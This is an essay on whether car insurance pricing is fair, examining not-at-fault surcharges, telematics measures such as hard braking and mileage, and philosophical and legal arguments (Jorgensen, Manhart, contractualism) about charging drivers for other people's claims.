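*Major Insurance Companies Raise Premiums After Not-At-Fault Accidents* (Consumer Federation of America, 2017) compared quotes from five large insurers in ten American cities. The quotes were for two fictional 30-year-old women who lived at the same address, drove the same model of car the same distance, and differed only in characteristics that tend to go with income. After a crash the driver had not caused, Progressive raised the price in every test where state law allowed it. GEICO and Farmers sometimes raised it by 10% or more, Allstate did so occasionally, and State Farm never did. The average increase was $78 (6.6%) for the customer with the higher-income profile and $208 (9.6%) for the other.

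Insurers disputed the study in Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurers Dispute Consumer Report on Tactics Used in No-Fault Accidents* (2017), saying that fault is rarely all on one side and that the innocent driver's insurer often has costs too. A trade association added that the lower-income customer had no previous insurance, while the other had three years with one insurer. Prior insurance may therefore explain some of the gap between the two women, but this doesn't affect the finding that some companies raise the price after a crash the customer did not cause. State Farm's practice suggests that a large insurer can manage without doing so.

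British insurers also charge drivers more after accidents that were not their fault. Which?'s *I claimed on my car insurance while renewing it* describes a customer of ten years whose renewal price had already gone up by £302, and who then had to pay another £184 after a minor accident that was not the customer's fault. Matt Connell, a director of the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, paid 10% more after a similar accident and told Insurance Times that he could see why. He said the insurer would assume that he often drives where accidents are likely, and that the next one might not be his fault either.

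If Connell's explanation is right, the insurer would be charging the driver who was hit more because other people who had been hit went on to make more claims. Ruth's complaint applies here too, since this is the same reasoning as charging her for hard braking. She could at least brake more gently, while he could only change his route. Connell's account is a plausible reason for the practice, but a regulator should ask for evidence that being hit predicts later claims.

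Several places forbid these surcharges, but the wording differs in ways that affect who is protected:

- California, in Public.Law's *CA Ins Code Section 491*, bans an increase if the driver was "not at fault, in any manner". Either the accident report or the insurer can decide that, and an insurer that contradicts the report has to investigate first. New Mexico has almost the same rule, in Justia's *Motor vehicle liability; not-at-fault accidents* (2024). A driver who was slightly at fault gets no protection from either.
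- Hawaii, in FindLaw's *Hawaii Revised Statutes Division 2. Business § 431:10C-208*, also stops insurers from taking away a discount. Without that, an insurer could remove a no-claims discount and say it had added no surcharge.
- Arkansas, in PocketLaw's *Cancellation, increase in premium, and negative risk rating prohibited*, bans an increase made "solely" because of such an accident. An insurer could still raise the price if it had another lawful reason.
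- France ignores accidents that a third party caused entirely, and halves the increase when the driver was partly at fault. Its clause also covers a parked car hit by somebody who drives off. In Britain, Confused.com's *How much does insurance increase after an accident* warns that insurers may record that case as the customer's fault, because they have nobody to recover the money from.

Maryland's rule is narrower. Insurers there may not cancel a policy over one or two not-at-fault claims in three years, but they could still raise the price, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2025). A 2025 bill proposed banning such increases too. The department could not estimate the bill's effect on what drivers pay because insurers might adjust their premiums in other ways. A 2026 bill in the Mississippi Legislature would make insurers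 refund any surcharge that broke a similar ban.

### Past claims and driving data as predictors

Few studies compare past claims directly with telematics. The European comparison in *Data Mining of Telematics Data* tested driving data against all the conventional factors together, so it doesn't show how driving data compares with the driver's record alone. The 2020 study ranked some telematics measures above the number of years without a claim. That ranking shows which variables mattered most in its model, but not how well a price based only on the record would have done.

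*Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* comes closer to this comparison. Duval, Boucher and Pigeon used a Canadian insurer's data on 117,268 contracts for 49,671 vehicles, including a log of every trip, about 118 million in total. They built three versions of a model, all using both conventional factors and driving data. Two versions treated each contract as unrelated to the vehicle's earlier ones. The third used the earlier contracts, including their claims, to adjust its forecast, much as a credibility weight does. The researchers tested all three on vehicles they had set aside, and the third did significantly better.

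Past claims still helped to predict new ones after the model accounted for driving data. However, the claims history was for the vehicle rather than the driver, and few histories were long because there were only about 2.4 contracts per vehicle. The trip logs recorded times, distances and top speeds but not braking or cornering. Past claims might have improved the predictions less if the logs had included these.

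Boucher and Pigeon kept the number of years without a claim in their final models, alongside the driving data. They counted the claims record among the factors that people generally accept.

Driving data can also serve as a driver's own record. *Weekly dynamic motor insurance ratemaking with a telematics signals bonus-malus score* (Yanez, Guillén and Nielsen, 2025) proposes a bonus-malus scale that counts events such as hard braking and acceleration instead of crashes, and updates the price every week. Ruth might go twenty years without a claim, but she brakes hard often enough to fill such a record within months. The record would consist entirely of her own driving, but the insurer would still need other people's claims to decide how much each hard stop should cost her.

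## Judging the argument that drivers pay for what others did

Even a price based on Ruth's own record depends on other people's claims. If using those claims were always unfair, nobody could set a fair premium, so critics need a narrower objection. The most careful arguments against using data about some people to make predictions about others come from criminal law and employment law, where people can lose their freedom or part of their pay as a result. Some of that reasoning also applies to car insurance.

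### Predicting crime from other people's crimes

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen examines the scores that American police, judges and parole boards use to predict who will offend. The first such tool, used in Chicago in 1933, sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history, earlier arrests and behaviour in prison. The parole board could then see how often past members of each group had been arrested again. Today's tools use more data, but Jorgensen points out that a score is still a statistic about people in a database who resemble the person in court. The insurer calculated Ruth's $1,200 in the same way.

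Jorgensen leaves aside the problems that come from using scores badly, such as racial bias in their errors, and asks whether an accurate score could still wrong somebody. Critics who think so complain that it becomes a crime to "belong to a reference class", the group whose history the prediction is based on.

She considers several explanations of the wrong. A lack of personal detail can't be the problem, because a decision based on a large database can be as detailed as anyone likes. She also cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who points out that more personal treatment can leave people worse off. A more promising explanation is that respect requires the state to presume that people obey the law until their own conduct shows otherwise. But a conviction ends that presumption, so it can't explain what is wrong with giving an offender a longer sentence because similar offenders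 were arrested again.

Jorgensen's own answer is that everyone has a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. One person's crimes don't weaken another person's claim to be free of extra costs, even if both belong to the same group. She objects to "treating wrongdoing by some as justification for imposing extra costs on others". Courts may still predict from a trait if it meets three conditions:

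- The person must have deliberate control over the trait and a real chance of avoiding it. This excludes age, sex and race, and also things that people can rarely escape in practice, such as a home in a high-crime neighbourhood or a poor education.
- People must be able to find out that the trait counts, and roughly how, so that they can act on it or criticise it.
- If some people can't avoid an extra burden, the benefits to those same people must outweigh it. Benefits to society as a whole aren't enough.

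She suspects that few uses in criminal law could meet all three. The most promising use is against white-collar crime, partly because the people who commit it tend to be well off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. So she cares about how large the harm is and who suffers it, as well as where the prediction comes from.

### A true generalization about women

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on pension contributions that an employer had set much as an insurer sets premiums. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost the fund more, and the department took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, the Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers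 to discriminate against any individual because of sex.

Both sides agreed that the average was correct. But many of the women would die before the average man, after taking home smaller paychecks throughout their careers and without getting a longer pension in return. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that even a true generalization about a class isn't a good enough reason to disqualify an individual it doesn't fit. Ruth could make a similar argument, because at least 176 of the 200 drivers in her class will make no claim this year, yet they pay $200 more than drivers who brake gently for the same cover.

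The ruling gives her only limited support, because it depended on the trait. Congress had barred employers from treating people differently because of sex, and it has made no such rule about braking. Stevens wrote that fairness between classes was a matter for the legislature, and that the Court did not mean to revolutionize the insurance industry. An employer could still make equal contributions for everybody and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. *Manhart* therefore supports a legislature that wants to forbid the use of a particular trait, even one that predicts costs accurately, but not a general ban on predicting from groups.

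The Court also overturned an order to refund the women, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have believed that the charge was lawful. A legislature that bans a pricing factor likewise has to decide whether insurers must refund premiums customers have already paid.

### Applying Jorgensen's conditions to a premium

Jorgensen was writing about criminal law. She says that the right to individual treatment, as she reads it, has a content specific to criminal law, although she allows that people may have a similar moral claim in other dealings. Applying her conditions to a premium extends her argument, and there are good reasons to hesitate. An insurer can't arrest anybody, and Ruth's premium doesn't accuse her of anything. Some of the 24 claims behind it probably involved bad luck and no wrongdoing.

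The main reason to make the extension is that the state requires Ruth to buy the policy. Private companies decide how to divide the cost among drivers, but a legislature that compels people to pay should be able to justify the division to those who pay most.

Tesla does well on transparency because it publishes its scoring rules, but most insurers keep theirs secret. An insurer might object that customers who know the rules will cheat. Jorgensen argues that publishing a measure defeats its purpose only if people can easily improve the measure without improving the thing it predicts. Her example is the American law school entrance test, where applicants who practise reasoning to get a better mark also get better at reasoning. In the same way, a driver who slows down to get a better score becomes safer, but one who leaves the phone at home for risky trips does not. Insurers therefore have a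 better case for secrecy about how they detect missing trips than about how they score speed.

The condition on burdens is harder to meet. Ruth herself would need to gain from monitoring, but at $1,200 she pays $200 more than under the pooled price. Her class's claims would have to fall from 24 a year to 20 before its price came down to the $1,000 everybody used to pay. If monitoring made her class drive that much more safely, she would have little complaint on this ground. If it only sorted customers, the gentle brakers would benefit at her expense. A regulator can ask an insurer to show which has happened by comparing the claims of high-priced drivers before and after they joined, and with those of similar drivers who didn't join.

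### The reply that a premium is a price

Insurers can answer that a premium isn't a punishment. A criminal court has to decide whether somebody is guilty, and a wrong verdict punishes an innocent person. The insurer charges Ruth for a 12% chance of a claim, and a year without one doesn't prove the forecast wrong. She also gets insurance cover for her money. Many prices depend on things that are nobody's fault. A courier, for example, may charge more to deliver to a remote farm.

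Unlike the farmer, who can refuse the delivery, Ruth can't refuse insurance and still drive legally. How much this matters depends on the size of the surcharge. An extra $200 would be unwelcome, but she could probably keep driving. The largest adjustments that Henckaerts and Antonio calculated were surcharges of more than 300%, which would raise a $1,000 premium to more than $4,000. At that price, some people would have to give up driving, and perhaps a job that depends on it, so the effect would be close to that of a penalty.

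In *Statistical Discrimination* (2016), the political philosopher Annabelle Lever sets a similar limit. She sees nothing inherently wrong with charging inexperienced drivers more, as long as the difference doesn't make it nearly impossible for most young people to drive. If it does, they can't gain the experience that would lower their premiums.

People who claim that a premium carries no blame can't also argue that dangerous drivers deserve to pay more, unless they are ready to show that the particular driver is dangerous.

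A related reply is that Ruth chose to enrol, and that most customers of these programmes don't see their price rise. She can leave, but the discounts also affect people who never joined. If the number of claims stays the same, giving 800 gentle brakers $50 off each leaves the insurer $40,000 short, which other customers must cover. Jorgensen has a similar worry about courts that would use scores only to release people or shorten their sentences. The benefits would go mostly to people without signs of disadvantage, and the majority would then find it easier to ignore everybody else.

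### The reply that every forecast uses other people

Lippert-Rasmussen holds, in Lever's summary, that there is nothing obviously wrong with judging by statistics when finer evidence is unavailable or too hard to get. If a particular use of statistics is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason. Lever's example is an employer who won't hire women of childbearing age because they may take maternity leave. A feminist objects that this penalizes women for their fertility, and that objection would apply even if the employer's statistics were perfect.

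The reply is correct, but some uses of other people's accidents are worse than others. Lippert-Rasmussen has himself discussed a principle that people shouldn't be disadvantaged by something that reflects other people's choices. *On discrimination in health insurance* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2020) gives a hypothetical case that fits this principle, in which people who go to soccer matches have higher health costs. Going to a match doesn't make anybody ill, and the real cause might be something like social class. A healthy fan who was charged more would be paying for other fans' health costs.

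Smoking is different because it would damage a smoker's lungs even if nobody else had ever smoked. His higher premium is also based on other smokers' illnesses, but the insurer uses those only to estimate how much damage to expect.

Speeding resembles smoking in this respect. Hard braking could resemble either, depending on why the driver does it. Suppose that half the drivers in Ruth's class brake hard because they follow the car in front too closely, and the other half because they drive in city traffic. The claims might then divide like this:

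| Group | Drivers | Claims in a year | Expected cost per driver | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard brakers who follow too closely | 100 | 16 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Hard brakers in city traffic | 100 | 8 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Gentle brakers | 800 | 76 | $950 | $950 |

The city drivers pay $250 more than the gentle brakers, although they cost the insurer $150 less. Each city driver pays $400 a year towards the tailgaters' claims. If Ruth is a city driver, her complaint is literally true.

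These numbers are invented, and city traffic might instead make her riskier than the rest of her class, in which case the others would be paying for her. An insurer that records location or type of road, as some do, can check by comparing claims within the class. Most of the research that Qi and colleagues reviewed left out such context, so published studies won't show which is true for a particular company.

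Under Lippert-Rasmussen's proviso about finer evidence, an insurer can defend a crude class when better information would be hard to get, but its defence is weaker when it already holds the trip records that would separate the two groups. No amount of data would end the complaint completely, though, because the insurer could split the city drivers again and each new class would still contain people of different risk.

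### The reply that a pooled price does the same thing

If the insurer charged everybody $1,000, the 800 gentle brakers would together pay $40,000 a year towards the claims of Ruth's class. Insurers conclude that it is the pooled price that makes drivers pay for what others did.

In *Manhart*, the department made the same argument, that men would subsidize women's pensions without the extra charge. Stevens replied that when insurers group risks, "the better risks always subsidize the poorer risks". Healthy workers help pay less healthy workers' medical bills, and unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions. He thought that only habit made one of these subsidies seem less fair than another. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) contrasts actuarial fairness with solidarity fairness, under which the many pay for the misfortunes of the few. A cross-subsidy is unfair only on the actuarial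 view, so pointing one out doesn't show that this view is right.

The two prices also spread the cost differently. Under the pooled price, 800 people each pay $50 more than their class costs. Under the class price, 200 people each pay $200 more than they did before. Contractualist philosophers compare individuals' complaints instead of adding them up, so many small complaints can't outweigh one large one. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne use this reasoning against risk-based health premiums, and on the figures alone it favours Ruth. A gentle braker could reply that Ruth can avoid the $200 by driving differently, while gentle brakers can do nothing to avoid the $50, and this is a strong reply if it is true.

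Car insurance also differs from health insurance in that a pooled price gives drivers less reason to be careful, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers. This is an argument for charging by risk regardless of what Ruth deserves, but it applies only to conduct that drivers will change when the price changes.

Competition also limits what a single insurer can do. If one company keeps the $1,000 price, a rival can offer the gentle brakers $950. Once they leave, the first company has only Ruth's class and must charge $1,200 anyway. Economists call this adverse selection, and insurers often cite it against limits on their pricing. A rule that binds every insurer prevents it, because no rival may use braking to identify cheaper customers. Low-risk drivers could avoid the rule only by giving up their cars or driving uninsured, and few would do either to save $50. The insurers' argument is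 stronger against a rule that raised some drivers' premiums by hundreds of dollars, since many Americans already drive uninsured.

### Nobody knows Ruth's true risk

Insurers say that the $1,200 is the expected cost of Ruth's own claims. But her true risk is unknown. The insurer can see only how groups turned out, and Ruth belongs to many groups. On the invented figures so far, her expected cost is:

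- $1,000 as one of all the insurer's customers
- $1,200 as a hard braker
- $800 as a hard braker in city traffic
- about $430 or $830 as a hard braker with fifteen clean years, depending on how much drivers in her class differ from one another.

A competent actuary could defend any of the figures above. Heras, Pradier and Teira explain that, for actuaries, a price is fair if customers with the same risk pay the same, an idea they trace to Aristotle's principle of justice in exchange. But whether two people have "the same risk" depends on what the insurer has measured, so the rule doesn't single out one figure. An insurer can truthfully tell Ruth that drivers who brake like her cost $1,200 on average, but its evidence doesn't show that she herself costs that much.

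Accurate averages can also support bad conclusions. Barry and Charpentier recount how Massachusetts in 1884 forbade life insurers to charge Black and white customers different premiums. In 1896, with support from the insurer Prudential, Frederick Hoffman published a book showing that Black Americans died younger. He argued that the statistics made it unfair to charge both groups the same, so insurers could obey the law only by refusing Black customers. Hoffman attributed the difference to race itself, where others would have looked to living conditions.

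Insurers can reasonably reply that Ruth's true risk is also unknown under a pooled price or one based on her own record, so not knowing it is no reason to prefer those prices. The $1,200 comes closer to the average cost of people like her than $1,000 does, and a regulator can test that on later claims. But if the $1,200 is one estimate among several, as this answer implies, insurers can't treat it as a neutral starting point and call every departure from it a subsidy.

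*A contractarian approach to actuarial fairness* offers a rival definition that doesn't need a true risk. The fair price is whatever the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. Driving data makes that equality harder to reach. Ruth knows her route and her habits, but the insurer knows how often people with her score make claims, and she can't learn that unless it tells her. On this view, the insurer ought to show her the claim rate before she accepts the price. The law also weakens her agreement, because it requires her to buy insurance from someone.

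### An egalitarian case for charging by risk

Most people who defend risk-based prices appeal to efficiency or to the idea that everyone should pay their own way. There is also an argument from equality, which looks at how much each customer gains by having insurance. The gain is the most that the customer would have paid, minus the price. Suppose every driver would pay up to 25% more than his or her expected cost to avoid the risk of a large bill:

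| | Expected cost | Most they would pay | Gain at the pooled price of $1,000 | Gain at the class price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $1,200 | $1,500 | $500 | $300 |
| A gentle braker | $950 | $1,187.50 | $187.50 | $237.50 |

The 1,000 customers gain $250,000 in total under either the pooled price or the class prices. Ruth gains $312.50 more than a gentle braker at the pooled price, but only $62.50 more at the class prices. Insurance works only because many people join, so nobody has a special claim to the gain, and the class prices share it more equally.

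The equal gains argument has an advantage over the usual ones because it would justify every class that makes prices more accurate, whereas adverse selection justifies only enough classes to keep low-risk customers from leaving. It also doesn't claim that low-risk people deserve their good luck, so somebody who accepts it can still want the government to help high-risk people through taxes and benefits.

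The argument depends, however, on people with higher expected costs being willing to pay more. That is plausible for optional insurance. When the law requires insurance to drive, what people will pay also depends on how badly they need the car. A nurse who works nights and brakes gently may be willing to pay far more than a pensioner who brakes hard and lives beside a railway station, and pricing by risk could then widen the difference in their gains. The method would also count poor people's gains as small, because they can't pay much for anything. The argument is weakest for compulsory cover and better for optional cover, such as damage to the customer's own car.

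### An egalitarian case against it

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne make the opposite argument about health insurance that is compulsory or that the state subsidizes. They compare a world in which insurers charge by risk with one in which they don't. If insurers only redistribute costs, the total is the same in both worlds, but different people pay. When insurers charge by risk, sick people pay more on top of being ill, and they may also feel stigmatized. Someone choosing between the two worlds without knowing whether they would be healthy, as in the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment, would reject prices that make the worst-off even worse off.

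They accept that responsibility could change the answer, and set three necessary conditions for charging by a trait. The customer must be responsible for the trait, the trait must cause the higher costs, and it must be reasonable to expect the customer to know that it does. None of the traits they examine meets all three. Smoking and drinking fail because genes and upbringing contribute to addiction and an insurer can't measure how much. When in doubt, they would rather charge everybody slightly more than charge a few people heavily for something they couldn't help.

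They do make a possible exception for risks that people clearly choose, such as climbing, bungee-jumping or travel to dangerous countries. Much of driving seems closer to these than to illness. People who speed are responsible for doing so, and every driver knows that speeding causes accidents. The exception is much harder to apply to the share of trips on Tuesdays, which was one of the more useful telematics measures in the 2020 study of 49 variables. Driving on a Tuesday doesn't plausibly cause crashes, and no customer could be expected to guess that it affects the price.

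Ruth's commute is harder to classify. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne discuss someone who moves to a region for a better job, knowing that a shortage of doctors makes treatment more expensive there. They hold the region's conditions responsible for the extra cost, not the person. Ruth could make the same argument about a city whose jobs are in the centre and whose roads are full.

The case against charging by risk is still weaker for cars than for health. A sick person already suffers from the condition that raises the premium, while a dangerous driver may suffer nothing until a crash, and then somebody else may suffer more. The first of the three harms therefore doesn't apply to dangerous drivers. The other two do, and they fall hardest on people whose high scores come from circumstances such as working nights.

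### Which versions hold, and against which prices

Ruth's complaint came in three versions, and the arguments affect each differently. The version about other people's conduct fails if taken strictly. It would make the pooled price, the no-claims discount and the price per mile unfair, along with the surcharge for hard braking, because an insurer needs other people's claims to set any of them.

A narrower form of the argument holds: an insurer shouldn't charge a driver more for a trait that goes with higher risk in other people but doesn't raise the driver's own. Insurers have lost arguments of this kind before. Barry and Charpentier describe American hearings on credit scores, where insurers said that a good score reflected careful behaviour. Public representatives showed that the scores predicted whether somebody would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have an accident.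 Barry and Charpentier also describe lawsuits in the 1980s over charging by sex in car insurance, where the plaintiffs argued that women cost less to insure only because they drove less. Driving data helps with that problem, because an insurer that records mileage has less need to use sex as a stand-in for it.

The argument fails if it demands that the price depend only on the driver's own record. Besides the practical problems, such a price would charge drivers for bad luck. Two people drive home equally fast on the same wet road, and one of them hits a child who runs out. Both took the same risk, and a price based on speed data would charge them both for it, but a price based on their records would charge only the one who had the accident.

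The argument is right that a driver's own record should count, through a credibility weight or something like it, and this applies to every price that ignores a long history. Counting the record matters most where a class mixes different kinds of driver. If Ruth is at first equally likely to be one of the tailgaters or one of the city drivers in the invented example, fifteen years without a claim raise the chance that she is a city driver to about 77%. Her expected cost falls from $1,200 to about $985, roughly what the gentle brakers pay.

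The control version comes through best. It leaves insurers free to learn from other people's accidents and limits only what they may charge for. Jorgensen requires control, and so do Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, used a similar idea in arguing against pricing by sex, which the court ruled against in 2011 on other grounds. Applied to particular prices, alongside the narrower objection about other people's conduct, the control version gives results like these:

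| The price rises with | Is the driver paying for others' conduct? | Can the driver avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Partly: new drivers do lack experience, but some are careful | No, except by waiting |
| Address | Partly: local traffic and theft affect any car kept there | Rarely, without moving house |
| Miles driven | Mostly not: each mile adds to the driver's own risk | Often, but not for necessary trips |
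| Speeding | Mostly not | Usually |
| Hard braking | Depends on why the driver brakes | Depends on the route and the traffic |
| Share of trips on Tuesdays | Yes, unless the insurer can show a cause | Only if the insurer discloses it |
| Being hit by somebody else | Yes, unless it predicts the driver's later claims | Hardly ever |

Control isn't enough to make a predictor fair. Jorgensen also rules out predictors that people can change but that belong to their private lives. A driver can avoid a surcharge for late-night trips by no longer visiting a partner or a sick parent after work, and a regulator may decide that an insurer shouldn't charge for that choice. A driver also doesn't really control a trait if changing it would cost more than the surcharge. If Ruth could avoid the extra $200 only by taking a job with an easier commute and $3,000 less pay, she would be right to say that she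 had no choice.

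## Checking which measured behaviours drivers control

Ruth has a strong complaint if she brakes hard because of city traffic that she can't reasonably avoid, and a weak one if she does so because she drives too close to the car in front. Her insurer can't tell which from its claims data. The data can show that people who brake as she does make more claims, but not whether she would make fewer if she braked gently, or how difficult or expensive it would be for her to change.

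For pricing purposes, a behaviour causes crashes if the same driver on the same roads would crash less often after giving it up. Drivers who avoid a surcharge by giving up such a behaviour become safer, but giving up something merely correlated with crashes, such as driving on Tuesdays, only improves their score.

### Phone use and speed

A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 30 mph covers about 27 metres without watching the road. Nobody seriously disputes that this causes crashes, and nearly every driver can easily put the phone away, though couriers who get their jobs through an app would find it harder. But phone use is hard to measure, because an app may record texts sent by a passenger, or from a bus, as the driver's.

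Such a mistake can lead an insurer to cancel a policy, which is worse for the customer than a surcharge. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5716945* is a decision on a complaint from a British man who had just passed his driving test and paid the insurer Advantage £3,361.65 up front. Advantage gave him a device for the car that paired with his phone, and the insurer could cancel the policy if his driving score fell below a set limit or he used the phone at the wheel. Less than four months later, Advantage told him that it was cancelling because of his score. Pairing the phone with the car should prevent the insurer from counting texts he sends on a bus, but not texts a passenger sends on his phone in the car.

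Simple physics explains why speed is dangerous. Suppose two cars are side by side, one at 30 mph and the other at 40, when a child steps out further down a dry road. Both drivers take a second to react and then brake equally hard. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still doing about 32 mph. Slowing down also adds little time to a journey, since 20 miles takes only about two minutes longer at 70 mph than at 80. Drivers sometimes speed because the traffic around them does, but they can usually still ease off. However, a box fitted in the car records whoever is driving, so a mother whose son borrows the car may pay for his speeding.

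Visavadia (2026), in *Dangerous braking and distracted driving trump speeding as motor risks*, reports new data from the British insurer Marshmallow that rank speeding below the other two risks. An insurer can use a ranking like this to predict claims, but the ranking doesn't show which habit does the most harm. Some speeding happens on clear main roads where crashes are rare, whereas hard braking often happens in near misses.

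### Hard braking

Progressive found that customers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles are 73% more likely to have an accident, according to Ben-Shahar. It also found that the safest drivers allow 39% more time and 32% more distance to stop. Ben-Shahar treats hard braking as a measure of speeding and of following too closely, and for many drivers it probably is.

A hard stop seldom causes a crash, except when the car behind runs into the driver, and it often prevents one. The danger comes from the short gap or late reaction before it. A driver can therefore improve their score by leaving more room, but also by going through a yellow light they should have stopped for. Tesla's exception for yellow lights removes part of this problem in its newer cars. Counting every hard stop also gives drivers a small reason not to brake hard in an emergency, although few are likely to think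 of their premium at that moment.

Hard braking also depends more on other people than speed or phone use does. When a car cuts in, it takes away the gap the driver behind had left, and that driver has to brake. In heavy traffic, leaving a careful gap encourages people to cut in. Ruth could drive exactly as an instructor would tell her and still have hard stops recorded.

An insurer could allow for this by comparing drivers who use the same roads at the same times. Suppose Ruth brakes hard 18 times in 1,000 miles, three times as often as the insurer's average customer. If drivers who make the same trip at the same hour average 15, only 3 of her 18 distinguish her from them. The road may still make her more likely to crash, and an insurer might reasonably charge for that. But it would then be charging for her route, which it may already have done through her postcode.

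### Miles driven

Each extra mile is another chance to crash, so distance causes claims, but risk doesn't rise in proportion to distance. People who drive a lot tend to be more practised and to do more of their driving on motorways. A study for the US Federal Highway Administration, which Ben-Shahar cites, suggests that their crash rate per mile can be lower. A flat rate per mile would then overcharge them.

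Drivers can cut some trips and not others. Before insurers had tracking devices, economists predicted that Americans would drive 8% to 10% less under per-mile premiums. One of these studies, from the Brookings Institution, predicted a fall of 13.5% in New Jersey, where premiums are high, and 5.7% in Wisconsin. Nobody had observed drivers making this change. Ben-Shahar doubts that the effect would be so large, because people pay for insurance in lump sums and don't think of it as part of the cost of the next trip.

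A long commute is the hardest mileage to give up. Somebody who commutes 30 miles each way on 230 days a year drives 13,800 miles. Ben-Shahar quotes an estimate that low-risk drivers would pay 2 to 4 cents a mile and high-risk drivers 10 to 20 cents. The commute would add $552 to the premium at 4 cents a mile and $1,380 at 10 cents. At the same rate, a colleague who lives five miles from work would pay a sixth as much for commuting. The commuter could move house, change jobs or share a car, but only sharing a car is cheap, and it requires a neighbour with the same hours.

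But charging by distance helps people who drive little, many of whom have low incomes. The Brookings study predicted that 63.5% of households with insured cars would save an average of $496 a year. A regulator worried about long commutes has to weigh that concern against these savings.

### Night driving

Angelica Solutions Services reports that regular night drivers were 17 times more likely than daytime-only drivers to have a claim above £50,000. The data cover 200,000 policy-years and more than 20,000 claims at Ingenie, a British broker for young drivers, and 90% of the customers were 25 or under.

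Darkness and tiredness cause crashes, but they can't explain all of that ratio for every driver. A nineteen-year-old driving friends home from a party at two in the morning differs in many ways from a 45-year-old nurse coming off a shift, and a figure from customers who were nearly all young is poor evidence about the nurse. Other people's drunk and exhausted driving also adds to her risk through no fault of her own. The nineteen-year-old can leave the party earlier or take a taxi. The nurse would need her employer to agree to day shifts, and she would probably lose the extra pay for nights.

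An insurer could try to tell the two apart. The nurse drives between the same two places at the same hours, so her record looks quite different from his. But the insurer has to record where she goes to use that difference, so a rule that protects drivers' locations conflicts with one that protects shift workers from crude night surcharges.

### Dangerous roads

Progressive's first trackers measured driving in high-risk areas as well as braking and cornering. Bad junctions and heavy traffic cause crashes, but a driver who passes through them didn't design the junctions and is only a small part of the traffic. Each additional driver also raises other people's accident costs. Ben-Shahar cites an estimate from the 1990s that put the increase in their insurance costs at $1,725 to $3,239 per additional driver.

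Some drivers can avoid a dangerous road by taking a slightly longer route. A driver whose street opens onto that road would have to move to avoid it. The city could lower that driver's risk by rebuilding the junction, but charging the driver more won't make the city do it.

Pricing by location data can still be fairer than pricing by address. A postcode price overcharges the person who lives beside a bad road and hardly uses it, and undercharges the person from a quiet village who drives along it every day. An insurer that records the roads a customer uses can correct both mistakes, but it then has a record of where the customer has been.

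### Whether monitored drivers drive more safely

If people drive better once an insurer monitors them and bases their premiums on the results, they must control at least part of what it measures. Ben-Shahar reviews most of the research. He strongly advocates telematics and estimates that it reduces fatal accidents by roughly 30%, so the studies are worth examining individually.

In the experiments, researchers controlled what drivers stood to lose or gain. Lars Hultkrantz and Gunnar Lindberg monitored Swedish drivers for two months and paid all of them for taking part. They reduced some drivers' payments each time those drivers broke the speed limit. Violations fell by 64% in that group and by 15% among drivers who kept the full payment. Losing money apparently changed driving much more than being monitored alone did. In a Dutch trial, offering young drivers up to €50 a month for keeping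 to the limit cut deliberate speeding by 14%.

Ben-Shahar infers a large fall in injuries from the Dutch result, using an estimate that a 5% reduction in speeding can prevent 10% of injury accidents and 20% of deaths. The inference is doubtful because such estimates normally relate accidents to average speed, and a driver who speeds 14% less often lowers their average speed by far less than 14%.

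In driving simulators, the same sort of incentive cut hard braking by 93%. Participants weren't late for work and had no real cars cutting in front of them, so the drop is mainly evidence that they understood what the researchers wanted.

Real customers changed less. Miremad Soleymanian and colleagues followed drivers in an American insurer's programme day by day, and found that hard braking fell by an average of 21% in the first couple of months. The fall was larger in states where insurance is expensive, and drivers who received a safety alert braked hard less often the next day. Young urban drivers improved the most, which suggests that people can brake hard less often even in a city. This counts only partly against Ruth, because about four in five of the hard stops remained, and the study can't show how many of those the drivers could have avoided.

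Fewer hard stops don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Using data on a million drivers from a national insurer, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman estimated that people became 30% safer on average while the insurer monitored them. But in the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, customers earned an average discount of 12% on all later premiums for as long as they stayed with the company, so a driver could drive less carefully after monitoring ended and keep the discount.

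If claims in Ruth's class fell by 30%, from 24 a year to about 17, its price would fall from $1,200 to about $840, below the old pooled price of $1,000.

Insurers disagree about how well monitoring works. Swift (2026), in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour*, reports that senior underwriters argued about the size of the effect at an industry event in June 2026. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *The Chartered Insurance Institute launches telematics consultation following inquest* (2026), holds that programmes with feedback can reduce speeding and unsafe driving, and mentions reported falls in accidents. An executive's doubts are weaker evidence than a study, but insurers see their own claims, and one that had 30% fewer of them would have a commercial reason to say so. The average may also hide big differences between programmes, since a customer who gets an alert after every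 trip has more to act on than one who sees a new price once a year.

### Who signs up

Comparing monitored drivers with everybody else can overstate or understate the effect of monitoring. Suppose half of an insurer's 10,000 customers are careful and make 3 claims a year per hundred drivers, while the other half make 7. A thousand customers enrol in monitoring, 800 of them careful. The enrolled group makes 3.8 claims per hundred and the rest about 5.1, so monitoring seems to prevent a quarter of claims even though nobody has changed how they drive.

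If 800 of the thousand came from the riskier half, drawn by the discount, the thousand would make 6.2 claims per hundred drivers without monitoring, against 4.9 for those who stayed out. Even if monitoring prevented a fifth of their claims, their claim rate would be no lower than that of the drivers who stayed out.

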